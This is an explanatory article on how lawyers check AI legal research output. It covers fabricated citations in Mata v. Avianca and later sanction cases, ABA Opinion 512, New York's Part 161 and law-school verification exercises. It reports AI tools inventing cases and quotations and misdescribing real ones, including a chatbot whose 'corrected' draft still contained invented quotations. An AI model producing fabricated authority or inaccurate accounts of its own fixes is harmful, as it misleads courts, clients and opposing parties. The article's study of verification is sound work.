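# Human review of AI legal research: what the rules of thumb require and where they fail

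## What the human reviewer of AI legal research is asked to do

Human review of AI legal research means that a person, usually a lawyer or a law librarian, checks an AI tool's output about the law before anyone acts on it. Lawyers use these tools to find and summarise statutes and court decisions, and to draft documents that cite them. The tools make mistakes, some of which look exactly like good work, so courts, bar associations and teachers tell lawyers to keep a "human in the loop". Most lawyers encounter that instruction as a heuristic, a short rule that stands in for a full analysis, such as "verify everything" or "read what you cite". How well such a rule protects against mistakes depends on what the reviewer does to follow it and which mistakes those checks can expose.

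### Research, citations and citators

A lawyer researching a legal question starts with the facts and the jurisdiction, meaning the state or country whose law governs. She often reads a treatise or practice guide first to learn the vocabulary and the leading authorities, then turns to the statute and the court decisions that interpret it. The judge in her case must follow rulings by higher courts in the same jurisdiction but can choose whether to follow rulings from elsewhere. For each useful decision, she looks up the cases it relies on and later cases that discuss it. She stops when new searches keep returning authorities she has already read.

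A citation is the address of an authority. For example, "678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)" refers to a decision that a federal trial court in New York issued in 2023, which begins on page 443 of volume 678 of a series of federal reports. A pinpoint adds the exact page or paragraph. A lawyer who attaches a citation to a sentence asserts that the authority exists, supports the sentence, and is still good law.

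Lawyers check the last of these with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that reversed, overruled or criticised it. The two main American ones are Shepard's, on the research platform Lexis, and KeyCite, on its rival Westlaw. Their lists can differ. For the 2023 decision just cited, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 289 later citations on Shepard's and 265 on KeyCite. Neither service shows whether the case supports the sentence the lawyer has written.

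### Chatbots and legal research tools

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answer by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. It doesn't consult law reports unless it also runs a search. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks the resulting errors, told the news agency AFP that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template with a case that never happened (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

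Most legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The tool searches a collection of real legal documents and gives the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer, usually with links. The model is less likely to invent a case because it has real ones to work from, but the search can miss the controlling case, and the model can misdescribe what the search found. Varun Magesh and colleagues measured error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial RAG tools, as UNC Law Library notes. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk persists even with products from trusted legal publishers, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they differ less from legal research tools than they used to, though what they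 retrieve may be a law report or a blog.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Public concern about these tools in court dates from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their opposition to a motion to dismiss, and said that their limited research subscription made federal precedent hard to reach. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists at least six nonexistent decisions cited in their filing. When the airline's counsel and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

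On 22 June 2023, in *Mata*, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith and based the sanction on both the original filing and their conduct after it was challenged. *Mata* became widely known among lawyers, but Charlotin lists an earlier case, an appeal in Western Australia from the previous month in which a self-represented man cited fictitious authorities, apparently with AI help.

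Judge Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with working links to the citations inside it, and took several days to remove it. During those days, a reviewer who hurriedly searched for *Varghese* on either platform could have found a convincing text.

### Fabrication, misrepresentation and missing authority

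An invented example shows how the errors differ. A tenant moves out without leaving a forwarding address, and her landlord keeps the deposit past the thirty-day limit in the state's statute. Her lawyer asks an AI tool whether the landlord owes a penalty. The tool answers that he owes double the deposit, whether or not the tenant left an address, and cites *Harlow v. Pine Street Apartments*, a decision of the state's intermediate appeals court.

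A fabrication is a citation to a decision that does not exist. The reviewer can detect it with an existence check, which means looking up the citation and confirming that the name, court, year, volume and page all belong to one real case. Searching by volume and page alone is not enough, because some fabrications attach an invented name to the real citation of an unrelated case. UNC Law Library reports that both platforms have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same volume and page.

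The reviewer has to look up the cited cases even when the statement of law sounds right. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarises *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), in which a lawyer cited two non-existent cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed. He had copied the citations from another brief.

Quotations can also be fabricated, even when the cited case is real. If *Harlow* exists but does not contain the quoted sentence, a lookup will find the case, and the reviewer will discover the problem only by opening the opinion and searching for the words.

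Now suppose that *Harlow* is real and the landlord in it did pay double, but the tenant had left an address, and the court said nothing about tenants who had not. The tool has misrepresented the case. To catch this, the reviewer needs to do a support check, which means reading the cited passage and asking whether it supports the statement. This takes legal judgment because she has to separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing. If there is no pinpoint citation, she must first find the passage.

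In the last version, *Harlow* is real and holds exactly what the tool reports. Two years later, the state's supreme court ruled in *Ortega v. Lindqvist* that the thirty days do not begin until the tenant supplies an address. The tool leaves *Ortega* out. This error is a missing authority, and neither the existence check nor the support check catches it. A citator would help if *Ortega* discussed *Harlow*. If the supreme court never mentioned the earlier case, the citator may show no problem, and the reviewer will find *Ortega* only by researching the question from scratch.

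Reading the output, however carefully, cannot replace that search. The same answer, word for word, would be correct in a state whose supreme court had never decided *Ortega*, so the reviewer cannot tell from the text alone that it is wrong here. An experienced housing lawyer might notice the gap, but only by drawing on her memory of the law. Williams (2026), a researcher at one of New York's appellate courts, likewise concludes in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the state's AI rules, that a reviewer must redo the work the tool was meant to do to find an omission. He cites a New York judge who regards neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

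### What the rules of thumb ask for

"Verify everything" implies checking that every citation and quotation exists and supports the point it is used for, whichever tool produced it. Even a lawyer who follows this rule fully checks only what is on the page. Williams also notes the argument that checking often uses up most of the time the tool saved.

"Read what you cite" requires a lawyer to open and read each authority, which catches fabrications and gives her a fair chance of spotting misrepresentations. American federal courts treat this as a legal duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis. In *Mercante v. Tarzia* (October 2026), Judge Margo Brodie held that lawyers must therefore read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (Greenberg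 Traurig, 2026) reports that she found a lawyer had violated Rule 11 by citing a case invented by an AI tool without checking it, though she imposed no sanction.

"Trust but verify" means the lawyer should use the output as a starting point and confirm it before relying on it. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn calls it the necessary watchword in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* The rule doesn't specify how much verifying is enough. Williams also objects that lawyers are in no position to trust tools whose reliability nobody has measured on similar tasks.

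The rule "treat the output as a junior's draft" means the reviewer should read it critically, question the reasoning and send it back for repair. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) recommends much the same. The comparison is weakest when the reviewer sends the draft back, because a junior can say which searches she ran and which cases she read, while a chatbot's account of its own research also has to be checked. The Straits Times describes a 2026 case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

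Under the rule "Match the checking to the risk," the lawyer first judges how likely an error is and what harm it would do, then decides how much to check. A doubtful citation can be acceptable in an exploratory memo but not in a filed brief. This is the only one of the five rules that openly permits less than full checking, and to apply it the lawyer needs some idea of how often the tool is wrong.

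### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula connects the tool's errors with the reviewer's:

errors left = citations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. If a hypothetical brief has 40 citations and 5% are wrong on average, it has two expected errors before review. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors leaves an average of one in every five briefs, while one who catches half leaves an average of one per brief.

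For a filed document, the chance of having no errors at all may matter more, since a single fake case can bring a sanction. If errors occur independently, each citation is still wrong after review with probability 0.05 × (1 − catch rate), so the chance that all 40 are correct is (1 − 0.05 × (1 − catch rate))^40. That chance is about 13% with no review, 36% at a 50% catch rate, and 82% at a 90% catch rate. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to catch between 97% and 98% of the errors.

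A reviewer who catches only 50% of errors is not necessarily careless. If half the errors are fabricated cases and half are misrepresentations of real ones, a reviewer who correctly checks that every cited case exists but reads none of the opinions will catch exactly half. Catch rates also fall when reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary evidence.

Real errors probably cluster, contrary to the independence assumption, because one bad session with a chatbot can spoil a whole filing, as in *Mata*. With the same average number of errors, clustering means more briefs with no errors and more errors per flawed brief. The formula also excludes missing authorities, since they are not among the 40 citations.

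### What the count of court cases can tell

The best-known public record of failed review is Charlotin's database. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, which downloaded the data two days later. The total was 1,455 on 17 May, so Charlotin added about five cases a day between those dates. Williams gives a higher total of 2,293 but no date.

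He includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, and some in which AI use was not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction. Another 885 involved people representing themselves.

The true number of such filings is certainly larger. According to *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, many errors escape notice, judges do not mention every error they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings never reach the research platforms. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing lawyers had missed the fake cases as well.

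Nobody can calculate an error rate from these entries, because they cover only filings with an error that whoever wrote them missed and somebody later caught. Nobody knows how many other AI-assisted filings contained no error or one that went unnoticed. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Wider use of AI, laxer checking or more watchful judges could each explain the rise. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in 114 American cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, but without knowing how many small and large firms file AI-assisted briefs, we cannot conclude that small firms check less well.

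The record is also skewed towards errors that are visible on the page. An analysis by the company LawDistrict, reported by Legal Reader, sorted 3,609 documented errors into 53% fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. Almost none of the errors, then, could be failures to cite relevant authority. A judge who finds that a brief overlooked the controlling case has little reason to suspect a chatbot, because lawyers also make that mistake without one.

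## How much checking the rules demand: ABA Formal Opinion 512 and New York's Part 161

American authorities disagree about how much of an AI tool's output a lawyer must check. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, advises that the amount depends on the tool and the task. Appeals courts in California and the Midwest have said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. New York's court system has written a model rule that its judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that it contains nothing invented.

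### Opinion 512 and the contract example

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The ABA drafts model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into their own binding rules, and the committee's opinions explain how it interprets the model rules. State bars do not have to follow those opinions, and the ABA cannot discipline anyone itself.

The committee reads the duty of competence as requiring lawyers to reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do and to check its output. In the passage Williams quotes, the "appropriate amount of independent verification or review" depends on the tool and the specific task. The committee accepts less checking when a lawyer uses a tool made for legal practice, or uses one for a discrete task such as generating ideas, especially if past experience with the tool gives her "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

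How much checking a chatbot's output needs depends on the task. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for possible defences to an eviction will research any defence she decides to use, so a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of her time. If she copies a case from the same chatbot into a brief without checking it, no one may look it up until the judge does.

In the committee's contract example, a lawyer has to summarise many long contracts. She first runs the tool on a small batch, reads those contracts herself and compares them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she may not have to read the rest herself.

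This is a form of sampling, and how much it proves depends on the size of the batch. Suppose a lawyer tests 30 of 300 contracts, chosen at random, and finds no errors. Even if 27 of the 300 summaries were wrong, a random batch of 30 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Her clean test is good evidence that the tool gets fewer than a tenth of the summaries wrong, but not of much more. To be equally confident that fewer than three of the 300 are wrong, she would need a clean batch of about 190. The committee gave no batch size or acceptable error rate.

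Opinion 512 is firmer about court filings. Before submitting AI output to a court, lawyers must review it, correct any misstatements of law, and add any controlling authority the tool left out.

### "Personally read and verified"

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, stated a stricter standard in March 2026. The lawyer Van Irion had filed several lawsuits for Glenn Whiting over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs that Irion and another lawyer, Russ Egli, filed on appeal. The judge left out typos and anything else that was arguably an honest mistake.

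The court ordered both lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited, say whether they had used generative AI, and explain how they had checked their citations. They refused and called the order void. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the fake citations. But Judge Bush wrote that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

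A citation in the appendix to his opinion shows why he asked for cases to be read as well as looked up. The briefs cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as a 2022 Sixth Circuit decision, but the volume and page they gave contain unrelated cases from a different appeals court. A search by name turns up a real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2023. Whiting's lawyers had cited *Jones* for the claim that people who represent themselves are exempt from a particular sanctions statute. The real decision does not hold this, and the court upheld sanctions under that statute. A hurried reviewer could have found the real case, corrected the citation and left the false claim in the brief.

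Judge Bush's main reason for the standard was that courts need to be able to trust lawyers. Because the judges couldn't trust these briefs, they had to check every citation themselves, and the city had to pay its own lawyers to answer baseless arguments. Quoting earlier decisions, he added that fake opinions damage the reputations of the judges and parties named in them. He also rejected the excuse that some of the cited cases were real. The court fined each lawyer $15,000, made them pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs, and referred the matter to the chief judge for possible discipline. He wrote that smaller fines had plainly failed to stop similar cases.

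Judge Bush took the phrase "read and verified" from the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), an appeal in an employment dispute. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so someone checking only that they existed would have passed most of the brief. For example, he quoted a 1989 decision as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics" used to gain an unfair advantage. The court searched that decision and found none of the words "frivolous", "unfair" or "tactics".

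According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran the result through three other chatbots. He had not read the cases. The court fined him $10,000 and rejected his defence that he did not know AI could invent authority, according to a case summary by the Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2025). The summary also quotes the court as saying that lawyers must read authorities to determine that they stand for the propositions cited, which is a support check.

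The California judges cited no earlier case for the standard, and the wording appears to be theirs, but the duty is older. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes that the warning "isn't new law", and federal judges derive a similar duty from Rule 11.

The two opinions differ slightly on who must read and verify. *Noland* requires it of the attorney responsible for submitting the document, while Judge Bush wrote only "a lawyer". The difference matters when a junior lawyer checks the citations and a partner signs. The partner has to read the cases as well under the California wording, but the junior's reading might be enough under the Sixth Circuit's. Neither court had to decide the point.

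Neither court punished anyone for failing to read a case that turned out to be real and relevant. In practice, judges enforce the duty to read only when they or the other side find an error, so a lawyer who skips the reading but makes no error will probably face no penalty.

### Whether Opinion 512 asks too little

The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that the ABA's advice will lead lawyers to file fake cases. It makes the same charge against Mississippi's Ethics Opinion 267, which NetForLawyers dates to November 2024. According to the Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinions*, a lawyer asked the Mississippi committee whether lawyers have an affirmative duty to verify "the accuracy and sufficiency of all work" that generative AI performs. The committee advised lawyers to "trust but verify" and copied the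 ABA's sentence about less checking word for word.

The National Law Review objects first to the word "trust". It says lawyers should treat output as unverified until they have confirmed it, because these tools produce plausible falsehoods. Its more serious objection is to letting past experience justify less checking. A lawyer who has used the same legal research tool for a year and never seen it invent a case appears to have a reasonable basis under Opinion 512 for checking less, in the task where fabrication does most harm. But the vendor may have replaced the underlying model last week. The ABA committee itself called generative AI "a rapidly moving target" and cited the Stanford study that found high error rates in legal research tools.

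The article does not mention that she knows only about the errors she noticed, which also makes her experience weaker evidence than it looks. If she checked fewer citations each month as her confidence grew, she may have found no fabrications in a year because the tool made none or because she missed them.

The article makes a narrower criticism of the contract example, that the ABA committee did not discuss whether the test batch resembles the other contracts, how serious a missed clause would be, or whether the vendor might change the tool between the test and the real job. The article would accept such a test for triage or a first pass, but argues that for anything more the test should be recent, specific to the matter and run on the same workflow and documents.

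A defender of Opinion 512 can answer that one level of checking for every task ignores large differences in cost and risk. The trade-off is easy to write down. If a check always finds an error when there is one, it pays for itself when

probability of an error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking up a citation takes her two minutes, or $10. If a fabricated case would cost her $5,000, the penalty in *Mata*, the lookup is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 500 is fabricated. When she is summarising the 300 contracts, reading one takes 40 minutes, or $200, and missing a clause would cost the client $2,000. Reading is then worthwhile only if the tool gets more than one summary in ten wrong, and her clean test of 30 contracts just about justifies leaving the rest unread. If a missed clause would cost $20,000, the threshold drops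 to one in a hundred and the test is far too small.

The calculation supports proportionate checking in general, but not the ABA's suggestion that a familiar legal research tool may need less checking. Looking up a case takes so little effort, and a fake case does so much harm, that a lawyer would need extraordinary evidence of reliability before skipping any lookup. The critic and the ABA are closer than the article's title implies, because the article also recommends a proportionate standard, though one with a high minimum. It says lawyers should verify output "according to risk", with independent confirmation whenever the output may affect legal advice, filings, factual statements or clients' rights.

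The conflict with *Noland* is also limited. The California court addressed citations in court filings, while the ABA committee covered everything a lawyer might do with AI, from brainstorming to contract review. A lawyer can follow both by reading every case she cites in a filing and deciding task by task how much else to check. The two conflict if she reads the ABA's "less independent verification" as permission to file citations from a trusted tool without reading the cases.

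### New York's Part 161

The New York Unified Court System's court rule on filings, *Part 161. Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases in all of the state's courts. Its policy is that courts should not forbid lawyers or parties to prepare papers with AI, or require them to disclose that they did. The stated reason is that anyone who submits a paper already has the same duties, whatever tools they used. The rule does not cover evidence.

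Part 161 includes the duty to check AI-assisted papers only in an appendix, as a model rule. Each New York judge may adopt the model for their own courtroom, write a different rule or have none. The court system encourages judges who want a rule to choose the model. A lawyer with cases before two judges in the same building may therefore have to certify her review to one but not the other.

New York's policy on permission and disclosure is uniform, as are the older duties of anyone who signs a court paper, but the AI-specific certificate depends on the judge. Official and professional summaries can give a different impression. The New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026* (2026), a notice to the profession, describes careful review as a requirement of the new rule for lawyers who use AI. In the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, Judge Gerald Lebovits describes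 Part 161 and the courts' internal AI policy as an attempt to set a uniform statewide minimum standard.

Where a judge has adopted the model rule, anyone who prepares a paper with AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the paper carefully, and independently confirm that it contains no invented authorities or other made-up material. Their signature certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains no such material. If the judge finds the certification false, sanctions may follow. The rule applies to papers served on the other side as well as those filed.

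This certificate covers less than the duty in *Noland*. In the earlier example of the tenant's deposit, suppose *Harlow* is a real case but the lawyer cited it for something it does not hold. Nothing in her brief is fictitious, so the new certificate is true. It is also true if the brief omits *Ortega*, the later ruling that defeats her argument. She may still have broken other rules. A signature on a New York court paper already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument, and lawyers also have professional duties. But a mistaken reading of a real case is not necessarily frivolous.

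In another respect, the certificate is very demanding, because the signer vouches for the result as well as the effort. If she looks up 39 of 40 citations correctly but misreads the search result for the last one, which is fake, her certificate is false despite her careful review. The judge can consider her care when deciding whether to impose a sanction.

The model rule applies to "every attorney or party", so a tenant defending her own eviction makes the same certification as a law firm. New York's older signing rule already binds people without lawyers, but the model rule adds an explicit duty to understand the AI tool and to review its output independently. Someone who turned to a chatbot because she could not afford legal advice may have no research subscription and little idea how to read a citation.

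Williams argues that the duty falls hardest on those least able to meet it. He cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, and he knows of no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. But exempting these people would burden their opponents, who have to answer a fictitious case whoever filed it. Most of the American decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Some judges have told researchers that AI makes these litigants' filings better organised but doesn't improve their arguments.

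Federal judges in New York set their own requirements. According to a late 2025 description by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Judge Broderick's standing orders require a certification when a party uses generative AI to prepare a filing, and he can strike documents that lack one. He doesn't require a certification when the party used AI only for research. This exemption is surprising because research is where a lawyer is most likely to pick up an invented case.

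### Williams's case that process has replaced evidence

Williams examined the rules, ethics opinions and training materials that govern AI use in New York's courts. He objects that lawyers lack the facts to make the judgment these documents call for. He describes that judgment as "appropriate reliance", a term from research on how people use automated systems. It means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

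Researchers can measure how well a lawyer checks AI answers by the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects, which is her catch rate. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. If she accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, she has accepted 95% of the right answers and her catch rate is 75%. A colleague who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no benefit from the tool.

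Williams matches each of the lawyer's duties to a part of this idea. To understand a tool's limitations, the lawyer must base her confidence in it on how well it performs. To check in proportion to the task, she must know which tasks it does well and which badly, since a tool that summarises short documents reliably may fail at drafting an argument from long ones. To review the output, she must decide whether to accept each piece of it. All three duties require her to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

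Those figures mostly do not exist. A few studies have measured how often particular tools went wrong at a single point in time, but their methods differ too much for the results to be compared. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, Williams reports, yet its guidelines still tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy. Instructors advise lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Legal aid organisations, which are short of staff and money, are advised to track their own error rates. One New York judge ran improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute.

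According to Williams, institutions fill the gap by writing policies, requiring training, running small trials and asking for signed certificates. These measures are easy to audit, but a reviewer told to "verify the output" still has to guess how much verification is enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material despite the firm's written policy requiring independent verification. Small trials produce evidence, but firms seldom record or share it, and it goes out of date when the tool changes. The ABA suggests that lawyers consult experts, but experts have no settled body of evidence to consult either. A certificate shows that someone accepted responsibility for the filing, but not that their review was likely to find the errors.

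Williams's argument is persuasive about the gap in knowledge, but less so about policies and training. He shows that policies and training do not produce error rates, but he does not measure whether lawyers who receive training or work under a policy file fewer fabricated cases than other lawyers. They might, even if nobody knows the error rate of the tools they use. *Withers* is one failure, and a court would have had no reason to write about a firm whose policy worked. Williams also studied a single state, and says that a comparison with others could strengthen or qualify his conclusions.

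A proportionate decision also doesn't always need a measured error rate. In the calculation above, the lawyer could justify looking up each citation whether the tool fabricates one in 20 or one in 200, because both rates are above her threshold of one in 500. For the contracts, her threshold was one in ten, so error rates of 2% and 20% would lead to different decisions. Williams's objection is strongest for work like this, where checking is expensive and the decision depends on an error rate that nobody knows.

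Williams also asks computer scientists for failure rates by task, which partly conflicts with his argument that each generated document is unique, so we can infer little about one from another. Still, if a tool misrepresented 10% of the cases it cited across a thousand realistic briefs, a lawyer would know she had to do more than confirm that the cases cited in her next brief exist, though she would not know which citations to distrust. The figure would help her less if her case came from another state or the vendor had since changed the model. Williams accepts this and wants every result published with the task, jurisdiction and version it applies to.

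### Five options when checking is expensive

Williams holds that a lawyer who can check something independently, such as whether a cited case exists, has to do so. When checking is costly, he gives her five options. Suppose that a client asks which of its 300 leases allow the landlord to raise the rent before 2030. The lawyer can:

- decline the task;
- do it without the tool, by reading the leases herself;
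- break it up, and use the tool only for parts where she knows its performance and can check the result, such as sorting the leases by expiry date;
- use the tool for everything and verify everything, even if that means reading all 300 leases;
- verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and take responsibility for the answer.

He thinks the professional rules permit all five, although some could still leave her liable if the answer is wrong. She may not pass on the tool's answer without any review.

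The choice is harder when the client has a limited budget. If the lawyer declines the work, the client goes without help. Reading every lease may cost more than the client can pay, and the tool then saves little or nothing, which other writers call the verification-value paradox. To break up the task, the lawyer has to know which parts the tool does well, and Williams says that evidence is missing. Many lawyers will end up with partial verification, as in the ABA's contract example, where a test batch gives some idea of the remaining risk.

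### Whether the strict standard escapes the objection

The standard in *Noland* requires a lawyer to read every case she cites, so she does not have to estimate how often her tool is wrong before deciding how many to read. To that extent, the standard avoids Williams's objection. It applies his fourth option, full verification, to the citations in a filing. The amount of reading is also predictable because it grows with the number of authorities cited, and a lawyer who finds it too much can cite fewer cases.

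The standard doesn't establish how well the reading catches errors. "Read and verified" could mean finding the quoted sentence and checking the paragraph around it, or reading the whole opinion and tracing its later history in a citator. The quicker check will expose an invented quotation but may not reveal that the court was describing the losing side's argument or that it limited its ruling a few pages later. Without measured catch rates, nobody can say how many misrepresentations each kind of reading misses, so Williams's question about detection remains unanswered.

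The duty also does not cover advice that never reaches a court, such as a letter telling the tenant she is owed double her deposit. In a filing, it covers only the authorities cited, so a lawyer who never found *Ortega* could still fully comply with *Noland*.

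## How law librarians teach verification

The courts in *Noland* and *Whiting* told lawyers to read and verify every citation. A student checking a chatbot's answer to a legal question also needs to know what to open first, what to look for in it and when she can stop. Law librarians, who teach research at many American law schools, have broken verification into steps that students can practise and instructors can mark.

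Some law librarians share their teaching materials. In *My Upper-Level AI and Legal Research Course* (2026), Crane offers other instructors the syllabus and assignments for her seven-week course at Penn State Dickinson Law. Lauren Diaz's *Advanced Legal Research with AI Tools Syllabus* (2026) describes a full-semester course at Nova Southeastern University in Florida that teaches a four-step method: plan, prompt, verify, document. Diaz has also published her checklists, slides and a bank of exercises with notes on marking.

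### Diaz's checklists

Before using a tool, students ask whether it suits the job. Diaz's *Checklists and Workflows for AI-Assisted Legal Research* lists eleven questions to ask about a new tool, including which sources it can access, whether it retrieves documents or writes text, whether it links to the actual authority, and whether it has a citator. From the answers, students learn which errors to expect, such as missing authorities from a tool that only retrieves documents, or fabrications from one that writes without searching current law.

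Eight further questions are about matching the tool to a task, such as whether it is summarising, extracting or generating, and whether the student can open the authorities it cites. None of the nineteen questions covers the tool's error rate, which Williams thinks is the figure lawyers most need.

Once the student has an output, she checks that each source exists and supports the claim it is cited for, then runs a citator. Diaz then has her search for what the tool left out, such as contrary authority or a recent amendment. In the syllabus, Diaz describes verification as three layers and warns that partial verification creates false confidence. The three layers do not include this last search, which is the only step designed to find a ruling like *Ortega* in the earlier deposit example.

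### The exercises and how instructors mark them

In the exercise "Source, Tool, or Not Authority?", from Diaz's *Teaching Legal Research in the Age of AI*, students label ten items as primary authority, secondary authority or a research tool, and state whether they could cite each one to a court as law. The items include a city noise ordinance, a treatise chapter, a chatbot's summary of adverse possession, and a headnote (a publisher's summary of a point in a case). For each tool or AI output, students also write one sentence on what a researcher must do before relying on it. For the headnote, a good answer would be to open the opinion and read the passage it summarises. The instructor marks the classification, the statement about citing, and the quality of the step the student proposes.

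The exercise teaches students that an AI summary is never law, even when it reads like a judicial opinion. The exercise has a category for secondary authority, but Diaz's slides of the same title list treatises as research aids alongside AI summaries, so instructors may need to decide where treatises belong. The difference matters because a treatise is one of the best places to look for a case that an AI tool has missed.

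Other exercises practise particular checks:

| Exercise | What the student does | What the instructor assesses | Error it helps her find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction-Blend Audit | Asks a chatbot about a tenant's deposit without naming a state, marks where the answer mixes states' rules, then finds the governing law | Whether she found the law independently and identified the mixing precisely | Misrepresentation and missing authority |
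| Holding or Dicta? | Labels each sentence of an AI case summary as something the court decided, a remark in passing, or wrong | Accuracy of the labels and of her corrected rule | Misrepresentation |
| The Polished Wrong Answer | Looks for errors in a confident summary without knowing how many there are | Number and accuracy of errors caught, and her account of why she missed others | Mainly misrepresentation |
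| Prompt Surgery | Turns a request for cases "proving" the client right into a neutral question | Whether the new prompt asks for authority against the client | Missing authority |
| Full Verification Run | Works through 13 checks on an AI answer | Completeness, and whether she read the sources | All three |
| Research Trail | Writes a one-page record of prompts, sources, checks and remaining doubts | Completeness and honesty | None directly, but others can retrace her work |

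Diaz calls mixing jurisdictions the most common AI research error but gives no figures. Fabricated citations were the most common in LawDistrict's count of documented errors, but that count overrepresents errors that are easy to notice.

The Full Verification Run also requires students to flag at least one real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. If the AI answer contains no such error, a student who wants full marks has a reason to flag a sound citation.

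In her own course, Diaz gives full credit for a good-faith effort on in-class assignments. Class participation, which includes those assignments, counts for 5% of the grade, and a timed final exam counts for 35%. Students may use any AI tool but must submit a research log and list the steps they took to verify all AI-assisted results. In one written reflection, a hallucinated citation lowers the grade by a full letter. The syllabus has no matching penalty for misdescribing a real case.

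### Checking a memo from start to finish

Diaz's "Familiarity" exercise includes a sample AI memo and a key to its errors, so it can show the whole procedure. The memo is for a shipper with damaged goods and concerns the Carmack Amendment, the federal statute on when a trucking company must pay for damage on an interstate journey. It concludes that the trucking company is "strictly and absolutely liable", has no defences, and also faces a state negligence claim. It cites a statute, three cases and a treatise.

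Students first rate their confidence in the memo from 1 to 10 and mark what they would check. They then research it, rate their confidence again and compare their findings with the nine problems in the key.

The student first looks up each authority in Westlaw or Lexis rather than through a web search or the chatbot. She cannot find *Trans-Global Freight Systems v. Apex Logistics*, although the memo quotes it and gives its volume, page, court and year. This is the only one of the nine problems that the key labels a fabrication. The 1964 Supreme Court decision *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Elmore & Stahl* is real, and so is the cited statute, section 14501 of title 49.

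Next she reads them. Section 14501 covers federal limits on state regulation, and the carrier liability rule is in section 14706. *Elmore & Stahl* contradicts the memo. A carrier can escape liability by proving both that it was not negligent and that the damage resulted from one of five causes: an act of God, a public enemy, the shipper's own fault, a public authority, or the nature of the goods. If the client shipped peaches that rotted on the way, the carrier may have a defence. The shipper won in that case, so a student who skimmed for the result could think the memo had described the case correctly.

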